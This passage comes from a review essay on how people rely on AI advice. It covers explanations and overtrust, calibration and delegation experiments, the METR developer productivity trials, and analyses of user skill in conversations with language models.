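Most importantly, the attribution doesn't show whether 68% is a good estimate. The shares are mathematically guaranteed to add up to the AI's prediction, even when the estimate is badly wrong. The lender can catch the mistake only if one of the reasons looks wrong to him, which takes knowledge of lending. Reasoning transparency therefore depends on the user's domain model, and it does little to protect users from an AI that is wrong for reasons that look sensible.

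### Steering a music recommender

There is still a good case for teaching people how a system works. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it when it becomes unsafe than drivers who only know how to operate it.

Kulesza and colleagues found some benefit from such teaching in an experiment where participants used a music recommender for five days to run personal radio stations. Half of them had a 15-minute lesson on how it chose songs, which should have helped them steer it. For example, the recommender gave extra weight to distinctive words when comparing artists, so asking for "Merseybeat" should work better than asking for "oldies".

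Participants answered six questions about how to get the results they wanted, once at the start and once at the end. Those who had the lesson scored higher both times. Five days of use did not improve either group's understanding, but it made the group without the lesson more confident. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the lesson group's.

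However, the taught group was not reliably more satisfied with its playlists. The people whose understanding improved most over the five days found adjusting the recommender more worth the effort and spent less time on it. In the taught group, people whose understanding improved more also made more adjustments. The untaught group showed no such link, which Kulesza and colleagues take as a sign that starting with a sound understanding helps people refine it.

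These links are weak. Improvement in understanding explained about 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found the effort. The link between understanding and adjustments differed between the taught and untaught groups, but with about 30 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The task also required no skill at spotting errors, because listeners know at once when they dislike a song. In most AI-advised decisions, a wrong answer is much harder to recognize.

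### The cover-letter experiment

Rismani and colleagues tested whether knowing how an AI works helps people catch its errors. They recruited 48 people who used English daily and had written cover letters before, but knew little about AI writing assistants. Each had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter of about 300 words for a customer-service job at a fictional company. Participants could press the tab key to see up to five suggested continuations from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They could also type instructions, such as "use positive language". The researchers programmed the assistant to put one grammar or spelling error into two of every five suggestions.

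Before writing, half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that covered the same material and also explained how the assistant worked. They learned that a language model produces a list of suggestions, that the program filters the list, and that changing the text or the instructions changes the suggestions. This group understood the assistant better. For example, 79% knew about the filtering, compared with 21% of the other group. Rismani and colleagues predicted that people who understood the assistant better would steer it more actively, accept fewer faulty suggestions and write cleaner letters.

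| Average result | Taught how to use it | Also taught how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the assistant answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 65% | 69% |
| Share of the letter typed by the participant | 61% | 58% |
| Accepted suggestions that contained an error | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Ease of use, rated out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The better-informed group's letters had more errors per word, as flagged by the grammar checker Grammarly. The gap was 0.67 standard deviations (*d* = 0.67), usually considered a moderate effect. The groups did not reliably differ in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, how many instructions they gave, or how much they wrote themselves. The researchers' grades for the letters' relevance, flow and tone did not reliably differ either.

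The better-informed group seems to have let more of the planted errors through. Of the suggestions it accepted, 22.6% contained an error, against 14.6% for the other group, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance. Someone choosing blindly would have picked a faulty suggestion about 40% of the time, so both groups were avoiding errors. Most participants told the interviewers they had noticed the errors, and none described knowingly leaving one in.

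Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust as a plausible explanation. Learning how the assistant worked may have made it seem more competent, so people checked its suggestions less carefully. Consistent with this, the better-informed group rated the assistant easier to use, but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for the number of ratings compared. In interviews, a few people in the other group said that not knowing how the assistant worked limited their trust, while some in the better-informed group said the lesson had given them confidence. Rismani and colleagues also consider a simpler possibility, that the better-informed participants paid more attention to a suggestion's content than to its spelling.

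The content of the lesson may matter as much as trust. A driver who learns how cruise control works also learns when it is likely to fail. The participants learned how a language model continues a text, but the errors came from a separate step that the video did not cover. Language models rarely make grammar mistakes, so someone who understood the video had good reason to expect grammatical sentences. The lesson explained the AI but not its error boundary, Bansal and colleagues' term for where an AI makes mistakes.

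The study is also small. With 24 people in each group, a measured gap of 0.67 is compatible with a true gap of anything from about 0.1 to 1.25. A pilot with eight people found the opposite result. Errors appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by people taught only to use the assistant, and in 11% of those accepted by people also taught how it worked. The researchers chose the main study's sample size based on the pilot's large gap, so the main study could reliably detect only large differences.

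Native English speakers were also unevenly divided, making up 16 of the 24 people taught only to use the assistant and 10 of the 24 in the better-informed group. After the researchers adjusted for native language, the differences in accepting faulty suggestions were no longer statistically significant. They did not report this adjustment for errors in the finished letters, where native language could matter most. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that learning how an AI works makes people worse at catching its errors, but better evidence against a large benefit, at least when the lesson doesn't cover where the errors are.

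### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand how a zipper or a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI produce the same illusion in 40 people supervised over video calls and 107 working online unsupervised.

Participants played lenders and saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of default. SHAP values appeared as red shading on facts that raised the estimate and blue on facts that lowered it. Participants could load new requests, or invent an applicant and see the AI's estimate. They then wrote down how they thought the AI worked, predicted its estimates for new applicants and saw how well they had done. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

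The online group rated their understanding at 4.3 after seeing the predictions alone and 4.8 after seeing the explanations. After they learned their test results, their rating fell to 3.6, lower than before they saw any explanation. The supervised group's rating fell from 4.6 to 3.7. On average, the online group got 2.7 of the 8 test questions right and the supervised group got 2.9. Guessing would have given an average of 1.9.

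So participants had learned something, but much less than they thought. Everyone saw explanations before taking the test, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped. It also tested whether people could predict the AI's estimates, and someone who could do that perfectly might still not know which estimates were wrong.

An explanation can also be clear about what it states but mislead users about what it leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested people on both the stated and unstated content of several kinds of explanation. With the explanations they found easiest, people understood the stated content well but misjudged the unstated content. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes one way this happens, when users draw conclusions about the AI's general behavior from an explanation of a single prediction. A lender who sees that having three dependents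 had no effect on one applicant's estimate might assume that it never does.

Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025), in *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, measured felt and actual understanding separately. They showed 293 people, mostly students in Germany, screens from a weather app and a sleep-tracking app. Each screen had a short written explanation of where the numbers came from, a graph with the same information, or neither. Participants then rated how well they understood each app and chose the best of four descriptions of how it worked.

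Written explanations helped people pick the right description, while graphs did not reliably help. Neither increased how well people felt they understood the apps, compared with seeing no explanation. Felt and actual understanding were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.13. Nobody used the apps or acted on their advice, so the experiment does not show whether people who understood them better would have relied on them more wisely.

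### Explanations and wrong advice

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), measured how people responded to bad AI advice. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw SHAP values. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers tampered with the data until it was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once in the 12 cases and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice slightly lowered their scores.

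Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can backfire. In their statistical model, people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both of these went with following wrong advice more often. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent followed wrong advice less often. But this effect was smaller, so overall, people who found the AI more transparent followed wrong advice more often.

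However, the explanations themselves made little difference to whether people followed wrong advice. The correlation between the two was 0.105, too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people. In the model, seeing explanations raised perceived transparency by 0.19, and perceived transparency raised the number of wrong switches by 0.17, so the effect of explanations through perceived transparency was about 0.03 (0.19 × 0.17). The study measured trust and responsibility only after the last car, so some participants may have reported trusting the AI because they had just gone along with it.

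In the experiment, people who saw explanations were not reliably better at accepting right answers or rejecting wrong ones. They also got no feedback on which answers were right. In the studies that Berger and colleagues pooled, teams given explanations without such feedback did worse than the better partner, human or AI, working alone.

Matschak and colleagues recommend safeguards such as having users record their own answer before they see the AI's explanation and warning them that the explanation may be imprecise. Rismani and colleagues suggest that designers focus less on explaining how a system works and more on features that show the quality of each suggestion or prompt people to reflect.

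### Showing doubt as well as reasons

The lender who sees a 68% risk of default needs to know how far to trust that figure. A measure of uncertainty helps with this more directly than a list of reasons does. Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. For example, nobody can tell from an application whether the borrower will lose her job next year. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the AI has learned, such as when its training data included few people with three dependents and a bad credit report.

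*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) studies how people rely on AI advice under both kinds of uncertainty. Each kind calls for a different response from the lender. If the AI has seen few such applicants and he has dealt with many, he has good reason to prefer his own judgment. If the outcome depends mostly on chance, he is unlikely to do better than the AI, and he might offer a smaller loan instead. A single confidence score combines the two kinds, so he can't tell from it which situation he is in.

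Showing users how uncertain an AI is can improve their decisions. But a user who learns that the AI is unsure still has to find a better answer, and the AI can also be wrong when it is confident.

### When the AI writes out its reasons

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, by working through a problem step by step or justifying an answer when a user asks. Anyone can read these explanations, but they don't make the model itself readable, because nothing guarantees that they match the computation behind the answer. SHAP values, by comparison, at least add up to the prediction they explain.

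An AI's written reasons can still help users catch mistakes, because users can check the claims in them. A user who finds a wrong sum has grounds to doubt the answer, even if they learn little from the text about how the model works. The explanation is then useful as evidence about the task, as a colleague's working would be.

People may not use an AI's reasons to judge its answers. In the architecture experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, participants mostly accepted GPT-4o's answers even when its reasons were false, either because they didn't notice or because they didn't count a false reason against the answer. This did them almost no harm in the experiment because the answers were always right, but an AI that gives bad reasons may also give wrong answers.

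*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an essay on people who turn to language models for personal advice, argues that fluent explanations make the problem worse. A model can link reasons and consequences neatly and use examples close to the user's life, so the user feels that the matter is clear and sees no need to check it elsewhere. The essay reports no experiment. Its argument extends the illusion of explanatory depth to language models, and Hein and colleagues' results fit it only in part, because their participants were more satisfied with written explanations than with graphs but also learned more from the written ones.

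Rismani and colleagues cite three studies from 2025, including one by Kim and colleagues on explanations and sources, as evidence that users with wrong expectations of language models may accept the models' output too readily. But in Rismani and colleagues' own experiment, people who understood the assistant more accurately accepted, if anything, more of its errors.

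## How do people learn when to trust their own judgment and when to trust the AI's?

A user can know how an AI reasons and still not know whether their own answer would be better. Suppose a loan officer can assess a bakery's application herself or leave it to an AI. On applications like this one, she is right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, so she should leave it to the AI. But she has to estimate both figures, and a mistake in either can lead her to the wrong choice.

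| Her estimate of herself | Her estimate of the AI | What she does | Chance that the decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | Leaves it to the AI | 80% |
| 85% | 80% | Decides herself | 70% |
| 70% | 65% | Decides herself | 70% |
| 85% | 95% | Leaves it to the AI | 80% |

She loses 10 percentage points if she overrates herself, and the same if she underrates the AI. If she overrates both by the same amount, she still chooses well, because the choice depends only on which estimate is higher. On an application where she is the better judge, she does worse if she trusts herself too little or the AI too much.

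When people are certain whether they can do a task, their estimate of the AI doesn't matter. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* that someone who knows they can do a task should do it, and someone who knows they can't loses nothing by handing it over, however weak the AI is. They call this self-knowledge metaknowledge, and in the paper's final version, from 2022, they conclude that people have too little of it to delegate well.

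### Who should hand work to whom?

Fügener and colleagues asked 449 online workers to label 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels for each. Some worked alone, while others knew the AI's overall accuracy and could delegate any photograph to it without seeing its answer. The researchers also calculated the results if the AI delegated instead. The AI labeled a photograph itself if its confidence was at least as high as the average person's accuracy, and otherwise used the answer of a participant who had labeled all 100.

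| Arrangement | Photographs labeled correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could hand photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that handed photographs to people | 87.0% |
| Every photograph goes to a partner who gets it right, if there is one | 89.9% |

People who could delegate to the AI did not score reliably higher than people who couldn't, and they would have scored higher by delegating every photograph. Yet the average person could correctly label about 13 of the 23 photographs that the AI got wrong. When the AI delegated to people, the team gained 10 of those 13. The AI could delegate well because its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Its average estimated chance of being right was 76.9%, and it labeled 77 of the 100 photographs correctly.

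A second experiment, with 453 people, tested whether participants were simply reluctant to use the AI. They rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group was advised to hand the AI every photograph they rated below 4, and for another group the program did this automatically. The share of photographs handed over rose from 13% to about 34%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with advice and 77.5% with automatic delegation, about what the AI achieved alone. On photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label correctly, participants' certainty was almost unrelated to how hard the photograph was.

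Fügener and colleagues' conclusion that people didn't know what they knew is a little harsh. When participants labeled a photograph themselves, they were right 43% of the time at the lowest level of certainty and 87% at the highest, so they had some sense of when they were right. If that 87% also held for the group with automatic delegation, which kept about two-thirds of the photographs, the AI must have been right on fewer than 60% of those it received. People may have been handing over photographs that were also hard for the AI. The researchers suggest that some participants may also have claimed to be certain so that they could keep a photograph. Either way, recognizing which photographs you are likely to get wrong helps only if the AI is likely to label them correctly.

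### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

At work, people seldom find out how they would have done without the AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) measured how wrong people can be about this. The researchers, from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude models from early 2025.

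Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their task time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR's own interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyzes the same data with a method designed for small samples and gets an interval that just includes no change. But both intervals are far from the 20% saving the developers believed in.

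The trial's result is more telling because developers who were allowed to use AI didn't have to. Someone who used it only when it would save time should have been at least as fast as without it. If the slowdown was real, the developers either picked the wrong tasks for the AI or used it for reasons other than speed, such as saving effort. They also had little chance of noticing the slowdown, because each did about 15 tasks of very different sizes, roughly half of them with AI. *Counting the Bandages* reports that the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

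Newer tools probably save time. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time when AI was allowed, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include no change. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

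Developers may now be right that AI speeds them up, but the belief has become harder to check because someone who never works without AI can't learn how fast they would be alone. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much it had raised the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that the staff lowered their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may also have overcorrected or do work that gains less from AI.

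### What feedback can teach

Holstein and Satzger propose performance feedback as the remedy. They cite Taudien and colleagues (2024), among others, for the claim that people often assess themselves poorly without outside information, which can lead them to rely on AI in the wrong cases. Individual feedback shows users their own record, ideally broken down by type of case. The loan officer might learn that she is right about 85% of cafés and 60% of building firms. Comparative feedback adds the AI's record. If the AI is right about 75% of each, she should judge the cafés herself and leave the building firms to the AI.

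Feedback on a handful of cases can easily mislead people. Suppose the officer's true accuracy on one type of application is 70% and the AI's is 80%, and their mistakes are independent. After ten applications, there is a 22% chance that she will have the better record by luck and an 18% chance that they will be tied.

The cases with known outcomes may also be unrepresentative. A bank finds out whether borrowers repay only if it lends to them, so a loan officer never learns which of the applicants she refused would have repaid. Even for the loans she approves, she may not find out for years. In other work, the right answer never becomes available. For example, nobody can say how long a particular programming task would have taken without AI.

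Seeing the AI fail can also distort people's judgment of it. Fügener and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistakes, even when the algorithm was better.

Fügener and colleagues also ran an experiment with 289 people that comes close to testing Holstein and Satzger's third proposition. One group saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after each of 100 photographs. They scored 54.4% and handed over 12.4% of the photographs to the AI. The group without feedback scored 53.4% and handed over 12.0%, so feedback made no detectable difference. The AI was right on 77% of the photographs, so both groups could have gained more than 20 percentage points by handing over everything.

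These participants may not have been trying very hard. They scored about 20 points below those in the earlier experiments, which the researchers link to a general decline in online workers' performance during the pandemic. Half of them handed over at most one photograph to the AI. Still, an attentive person should have learned from 100 rounds of accurate feedback on both partners that the AI was better.

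### Calibrating self-confidence

Those participants had to find the pattern in their results themselves. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested feedback that pointed it out. Their participants judged from profiles whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and stated their confidence in each answer.

Ma and colleagues used expected calibration error to measure how well confidence matched accuracy. To calculate it, they grouped a person's answers by stated confidence, found the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting larger groups more. Suppose someone is 60% confident in ten answers and gets six right, then 90% confident in ten others and gets seven right. The gaps are 0 and 20 points, so the error is 10 points. But a low error doesn't show that a person can tell their good answers from their bad ones. Someone who is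 70% confident every time and right 70% of the time has an error of zero, yet their confidence doesn't help them choose which cases to hand over to the AI.

In the first of three studies, 94 people worked with an AI. Those with larger calibration errors more often ended up with a wrong answer, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). These correlations could arise because people who were worse at the task were also worse at judging themselves.

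The second study, which didn't involve an AI, compared three ways to improve calibration. Some of the 241 participants had to say why their answer might be wrong before they rated their confidence. Others could bet up to 10 coins on each answer. The feedback group practiced on 20 extra profiles, learning after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. They then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy. All three groups answered more accurately than a group that had no help. Saying why an answer might be wrong and receiving feedback also improved calibration, but betting didn't. The group without help had the worst calibration, yet it rated its own confidence as more appropriate than the two better-calibrated groups rated theirs.

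Ma and colleagues then tested the feedback in AI-advised decisions with 117 people. The AI was right on 75% of the cases and showed its confidence. When participants disagreed with the AI, those who had received feedback sided with whichever of the two was more confident more often than those who had not. They also made fewer mistakes on cases where the AI was right, and their final answers were more accurate than both the other group's and the AI's.

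However, the feedback may have worked mainly by teaching people the task. The feedback group had seen the answers to 20 extra profiles, and its members were right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's advice. The advice didn't reliably improve their accuracy. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they were no more accurate than the other group, and they were no better at avoiding mistakes when the AI was wrong. The feedback seems to have improved their domain model more than their complementarity-awareness. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to give the other group the same 20 answers without the comments on confidence.

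Siding with the more confident partner also has a limit, because even well-calibrated confidence can mislead on individual cases. The AI's confidence was well calibrated. It was right on six of the ten cases where its confidence averaged 60%, and on nine of the ten where it averaged 90%. But its confidence was misleading on seven of the 20 cases, as it was unsure but right on six and sure but wrong on one. On such cases, participants who had received feedback made more errors than those who hadn't.

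### Letting a program make both estimates

If people are poor at estimating their own chance of being right, a program could do it for them. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma and mostly the same colleagues built one for the same income task. Each participant judged 20 profiles alone, and the program turned those answers into a set of rules, which the participant could correct. To estimate a participant's chance of being right on a new profile, the program applied their rules to the ten most similar past profiles and checked how many the rules got right, giving closer matches more weight.

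In a test with 30 people, the correlation between these estimates and participants' actual accuracy was 0.48. In cases that only the person or only the AI got right, comparing their estimated chances of being correct identified the right one 76% of the time. A simpler rule, which trusted the AI whenever its confidence was above 70%, did so 67% of the time.

The main experiment had 289 participants and an AI that was right 70% of the time. The experiment compared three ways of using the estimates to a baseline that showed only the AI's answer and its confidence.

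| What participants saw | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The AI's answer and both partners' estimated chances | 75.8% |
| The AI's answer, but only after giving their own when they were the likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| The AI's explanation, without its answer when they were the likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Only the version that asked participants for their own answer first was clearly better than showing the AI's confidence. The other two versions' advantages fell just short of statistical significance. All three helped mainly by making participants less likely to agree with the AI's wrong answers.

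When the program displayed its estimates, about a third of participants followed whichever partner had the higher estimate, and a quarter ignored the figures. Almost a quarter doubted that a program could judge their abilities. The other two versions didn't require participants to believe the estimates, because the program itself used the estimates to decide what to show. A team can therefore improve without the user learning anything about their own strengths. But the user then depends on the program, and the experiment didn't test whether people chose better after the program was removed.

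### When the user starts to judge like the AI

All of these methods assume that the person and the AI will keep making different mistakes. Holstein and Satzger warn that this may not last, and cite *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener et al., 2021) on the need to preserve what people can add. In that study, people who received an AI's advice became more accurate individually but lost some of the knowledge that the AI didn't have. Simulations based on the results suggested that groups of people with AI advice would be much worse at pooling their answers than groups without it.

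The photograph experiment shows how much a team could lose. On average, participants correctly labelled about 13 photographs that the AI got wrong and mislabelled about 18 that it got right. If they came to give the AI's answer on half of the photographs in each group, their own score would rise from about 72 to 74, but the best score a pair could reach would fall from 90 to 83.

One safeguard is to have people answer before they see the AI's advice, as the most successful version in *Who Should I Trust* did. About half the participants in that group said this made them think harder. It also records what people think without the AI, which shows whether their mistakes are becoming more like the AI's. But answering first takes extra time. Each session lasted only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the habit keeps people's judgment independent over months of use.

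Another option is to let the AI delegate the cases it is unsure about to people, who judge them without seeing its answer. Fügener and colleagues found that this still worked when they lowered the resolution of the photographs to make the task harder. The AI's own accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, but delegating to people could raise accuracy by 9 points. The drawback is that the AI decides which cases people see, so nobody checks those where it is confident and wrong. Delegation by the AI would also fall outside Holstein and Satzger's framework, in which a person makes the final decision.

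## Do people who understand a language model better get more out of it?

A loan officer who discusses an application with a language model has to decide what to ask, which facts to mention, when to press for a better answer and whether to accept the final one. In the formal model of AI-advised decisions, the AI's chance of being right is fixed for each case, but in a conversation it depends partly on what the user writes. Users who understand the AI may therefore get better answers from it and choose better between its answers and their own.

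The user's wording can matter a great deal. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave online workers multiple-choice questions on math, physics and morality from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. The workers discussed the questions with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. They couldn't copy and paste the questions and weren't told how to use the chatbot. Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user repeats the question, the model answers and the user submits that answer.

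GPT-4o on its own answered some questions correctly in all 50 trials, yet more than 300 conversations with users about these questions ended in a wrong answer. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the user didn't submit it. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer. Users had often asked a related but different question that left out something important. For example, one exam question asks which of four numbers could not give 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. Someone who typed only "what rounds to 500?" would have left out the four numbers and the unit of rounding.

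When people talk to each other, a listener who is missing something usually asks. Psychologists call the knowledge that two speakers share, and know they share, common ground. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites research showing that language models and people differ in how often they ask for clarification, and says that the work of repairing misunderstandings tends to fall on the user. It also cites a 2016 study in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they thought they were talking to an AI. Some newer products ask follow-up questions before starting a task, which takes some of this work off the user.

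### Ability alone and ability with an AI

If the user can affect how well a conversation goes, working with an AI may be a skill of its own. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) looked for this skill in Chang and colleagues' data, using 11,008 answers by 667 people to 396 questions. People answered three questions alone, then nine with a randomly assigned model.

In Riedl and Weidmann's study, people working alone got 55.5% of the questions right, while GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama alone got 39%. They estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by about 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised them by about 16, even though Llama alone did worse than the average person.

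Their analysis uses item response theory, the technique that Kelly and colleagues applied to people's beliefs about an AI. It gives each person one ability for working alone, *θ*, and another for working with an AI, *κ*. If *p* is the chance that a person answers a question correctly, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *β* when the person works alone, and *κ* − (*β* + *γ*) when they work with the AI.

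Here *β* is how hard the question is for people alone, and *γ* is how much harder or easier it becomes with the AI. The left side is zero when the chance is 50% and rises as the chance does. If *β* and *γ* are both zero, someone with a *θ* of 0 and a *κ* of 1.2 would be right 50% of the time alone and 77% with the AI.

The version with separate abilities for working alone and working with an AI predicted held-out answers better than a version with one ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, so the people who did best alone were likely, but not certain, to be among the best with an AI. That estimate used only three solo answers per person. Among people who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64. It is therefore uncertain how distinct the two abilities are, though both correlations are well below 1.

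The variance in ability between people was also 59% smaller with the AI than without it, and those who were weakest on their own gained the most. Riedl and Weidmann point out that this is partly a ceiling effect, since someone who already gets most questions right has little room to improve.

### Did the teams find answers that the AI lacked?

Raising people's scores is augmentation, which is easier to achieve than synergy. Riedl and Weidmann argue that these teams achieved synergy too. Part of their argument is that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. But they identified those questions by making the model answer with a single letter, without writing out any working. Language models do much worse at math under that restriction, which didn't apply in the conversations.

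Chang and colleagues tested the models both ways. Weighted by the number of questions in each subject, their results come to:

| Who answered | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, giving only a letter | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free to write out its answer | 87% | 64% |
| People working with the AI | 78% | 69–73% |

The range for Llama reflects whether people had to answer alone before they could chat. By the fairer standard in the second row, people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, both overall and in four of the five subjects (all except moral scenarios). People with Llama beat Llama alone, but most of that lead came from the moral scenarios. Llama was right on 49% of those, people with Llama on 72–74%, and people without any AI on 79%. The users seem to have judged right and wrong better than Llama did, and to have overruled it often enough to raise the team's overall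 score.

One of Riedl and Weidmann's analyses avoids this problem by using the scores of models that were free to write. In cases where both the person and the AI would probably have been wrong alone, teams were right about 4.6 percentage points more often than the better partner would have been (plausible range 0.9 to 8.1). This is evidence of synergy, but it is modest. The same analysis found that skill with an AI helped more on questions the AI tended to get right. This suggests that the skill is largely in getting a good answer from the AI and recognizing it, and less in correcting the AI when it fails.

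Riedl and Weidmann compare these conversations with one-way advice, using data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal and colleagues. In that study, 283 people judged reviews or solved logic puzzles alone, and 1,338 did the same tasks after seeing a fixed AI's answer, its confidence and an explanation, but couldn't ask it anything.

| Task | Accuracy of the AI | Change in people's accuracy where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong |
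|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 84% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 65% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

The teams beat both the people and the AI on average, but they did worse than people alone on all 23 items that the AI got wrong. They achieved between 21% and 38% of the gain possible from always choosing the answer of the partner who was right. There were only 20 logic puzzles, so the teams' lead on them might not hold with a different set.

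This is a striking contrast with the conversations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because the studies used different tasks and different kinds of AI. More importantly, they differed in what counted as the AI being wrong. Bansal and colleagues' participants saw a wrong answer on the screen, whereas GPT-4o may well have given the right answer in conversations about questions it "could not solve" when answering with a single letter.

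There is also some direct evidence that users can draw out answers the AI would rarely reach alone. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations that ended in the right answer to a question the model got right less than 10% of the time when answering alone in free text. In nearly half of them, the model had given the user the right answer. In about a tenth, it did so only after giving a wrong or unclear one. These figures leave out failed conversations, so they show that users can do this but not how often they do.

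One-way advice from a language model can help some people too. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) studied people who decided how much stock to order. Some of them used the model's reasoning to improve on both its decisions and their own, though the average effect on individuals was mixed. A group average alone would not show such individual gains, because it can beat both people and AI even when no one person does, if weak participants follow the AI and strong ones ignore it.

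### Theory of mind toward an AI

In human teams, theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know, believe and want, is a good predictor of how well someone works with others. Riedl and Weidmann looked for the same ability in what people wrote to the AI. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, read the original question and score each user's messages from 0 to 5. Users scored higher if they told the AI how much they knew ("I'm a beginner in physics"), asked it to check itself ("could you be wrong?") or said what kind of answer they needed. They scored lower if they asked it to "answer this question" without saying what the question was, or wrote as if to a search engine ("stomach hurts sharp pain").

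In Holstein and Satzger's terms, this is closest to the information-processing model, but it also includes keeping track of what the AI has and hasn't been told so far in the conversation, which their definition leaves out.

People with higher scores did better with the AI. Each extra point went with a rise of 0.65 in the log-odds of a right answer when people worked with the AI, on top of any link between the score and working alone. That is equivalent to going from a 50% chance of being right to about 66%. The link with working alone was 0.40, which Riedl and Weidmann treat as no reliable link. Both estimates are imprecise. The 0.65 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 1.26 and the 0.40 anywhere from −0.16 to 0.99, so people who score well may also be somewhat better alone. The scores also explain little of the variation in skill with an AI, as their correlation with the part of that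 skill unrelated to solo ability was 0.22.

Theory of mind scores also predicted how helpful the AI's replies were, as rated by GPT-4.1. This held when the researchers scored users only from their conversations about other questions. It also held within individual users, who got better replies on questions where they showed more theory of mind than usual. Riedl and Weidmann argue that a fixed trait, such as long experience with chatbots, could not explain this within-user pattern. Solo ability did not predict the quality of the replies, but it was measured from only three answers, and measures that rough tend to miss real relationships.

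The researchers acknowledge that the study is observational, so something else, such as education or motivation, could explain both the scores and the results. People may also write good prompts without thinking about the AI. A careful person may write a complete question out of habit, as they would in an email.

The scoring gives further reasons for caution. Users earned points for greetings and thanks, which have little to do with understanding a language model, although a narrower score without them gave a stronger result. The scores also covered everything the user wrote, including messages written after the AI had replied. Someone who gets a helpful reply may write "thanks" or ask a thoughtful follow-up question. The good reply would then have raised the score, rather than resulted from the user's understanding. That could explain part of the pattern within users, though not the link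 with scores from other questions.

Human raters agreed little about which messages showed theory of mind. The reliability of a single rater was 0.13, where 1 would be perfect. Riedl and Weidmann report a reliability of 0.83 for the average of the human ratings, but they seem to have calculated that figure as if each conversation had 32 ratings. Each conversation received about five, which gives a reliability of about 0.43 under the standard formula.

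How closely users stick to the wording of the original question may matter more. In the same analysis, this had the strongest link with the quality of the AI's replies, which were worse the further users' messages strayed from that wording. On an exam question, users usually do best to type it out in full. Knowing that the AI needs the full question is a very basic kind of understanding, and it doesn't help much when nobody has written a perfect question to copy.

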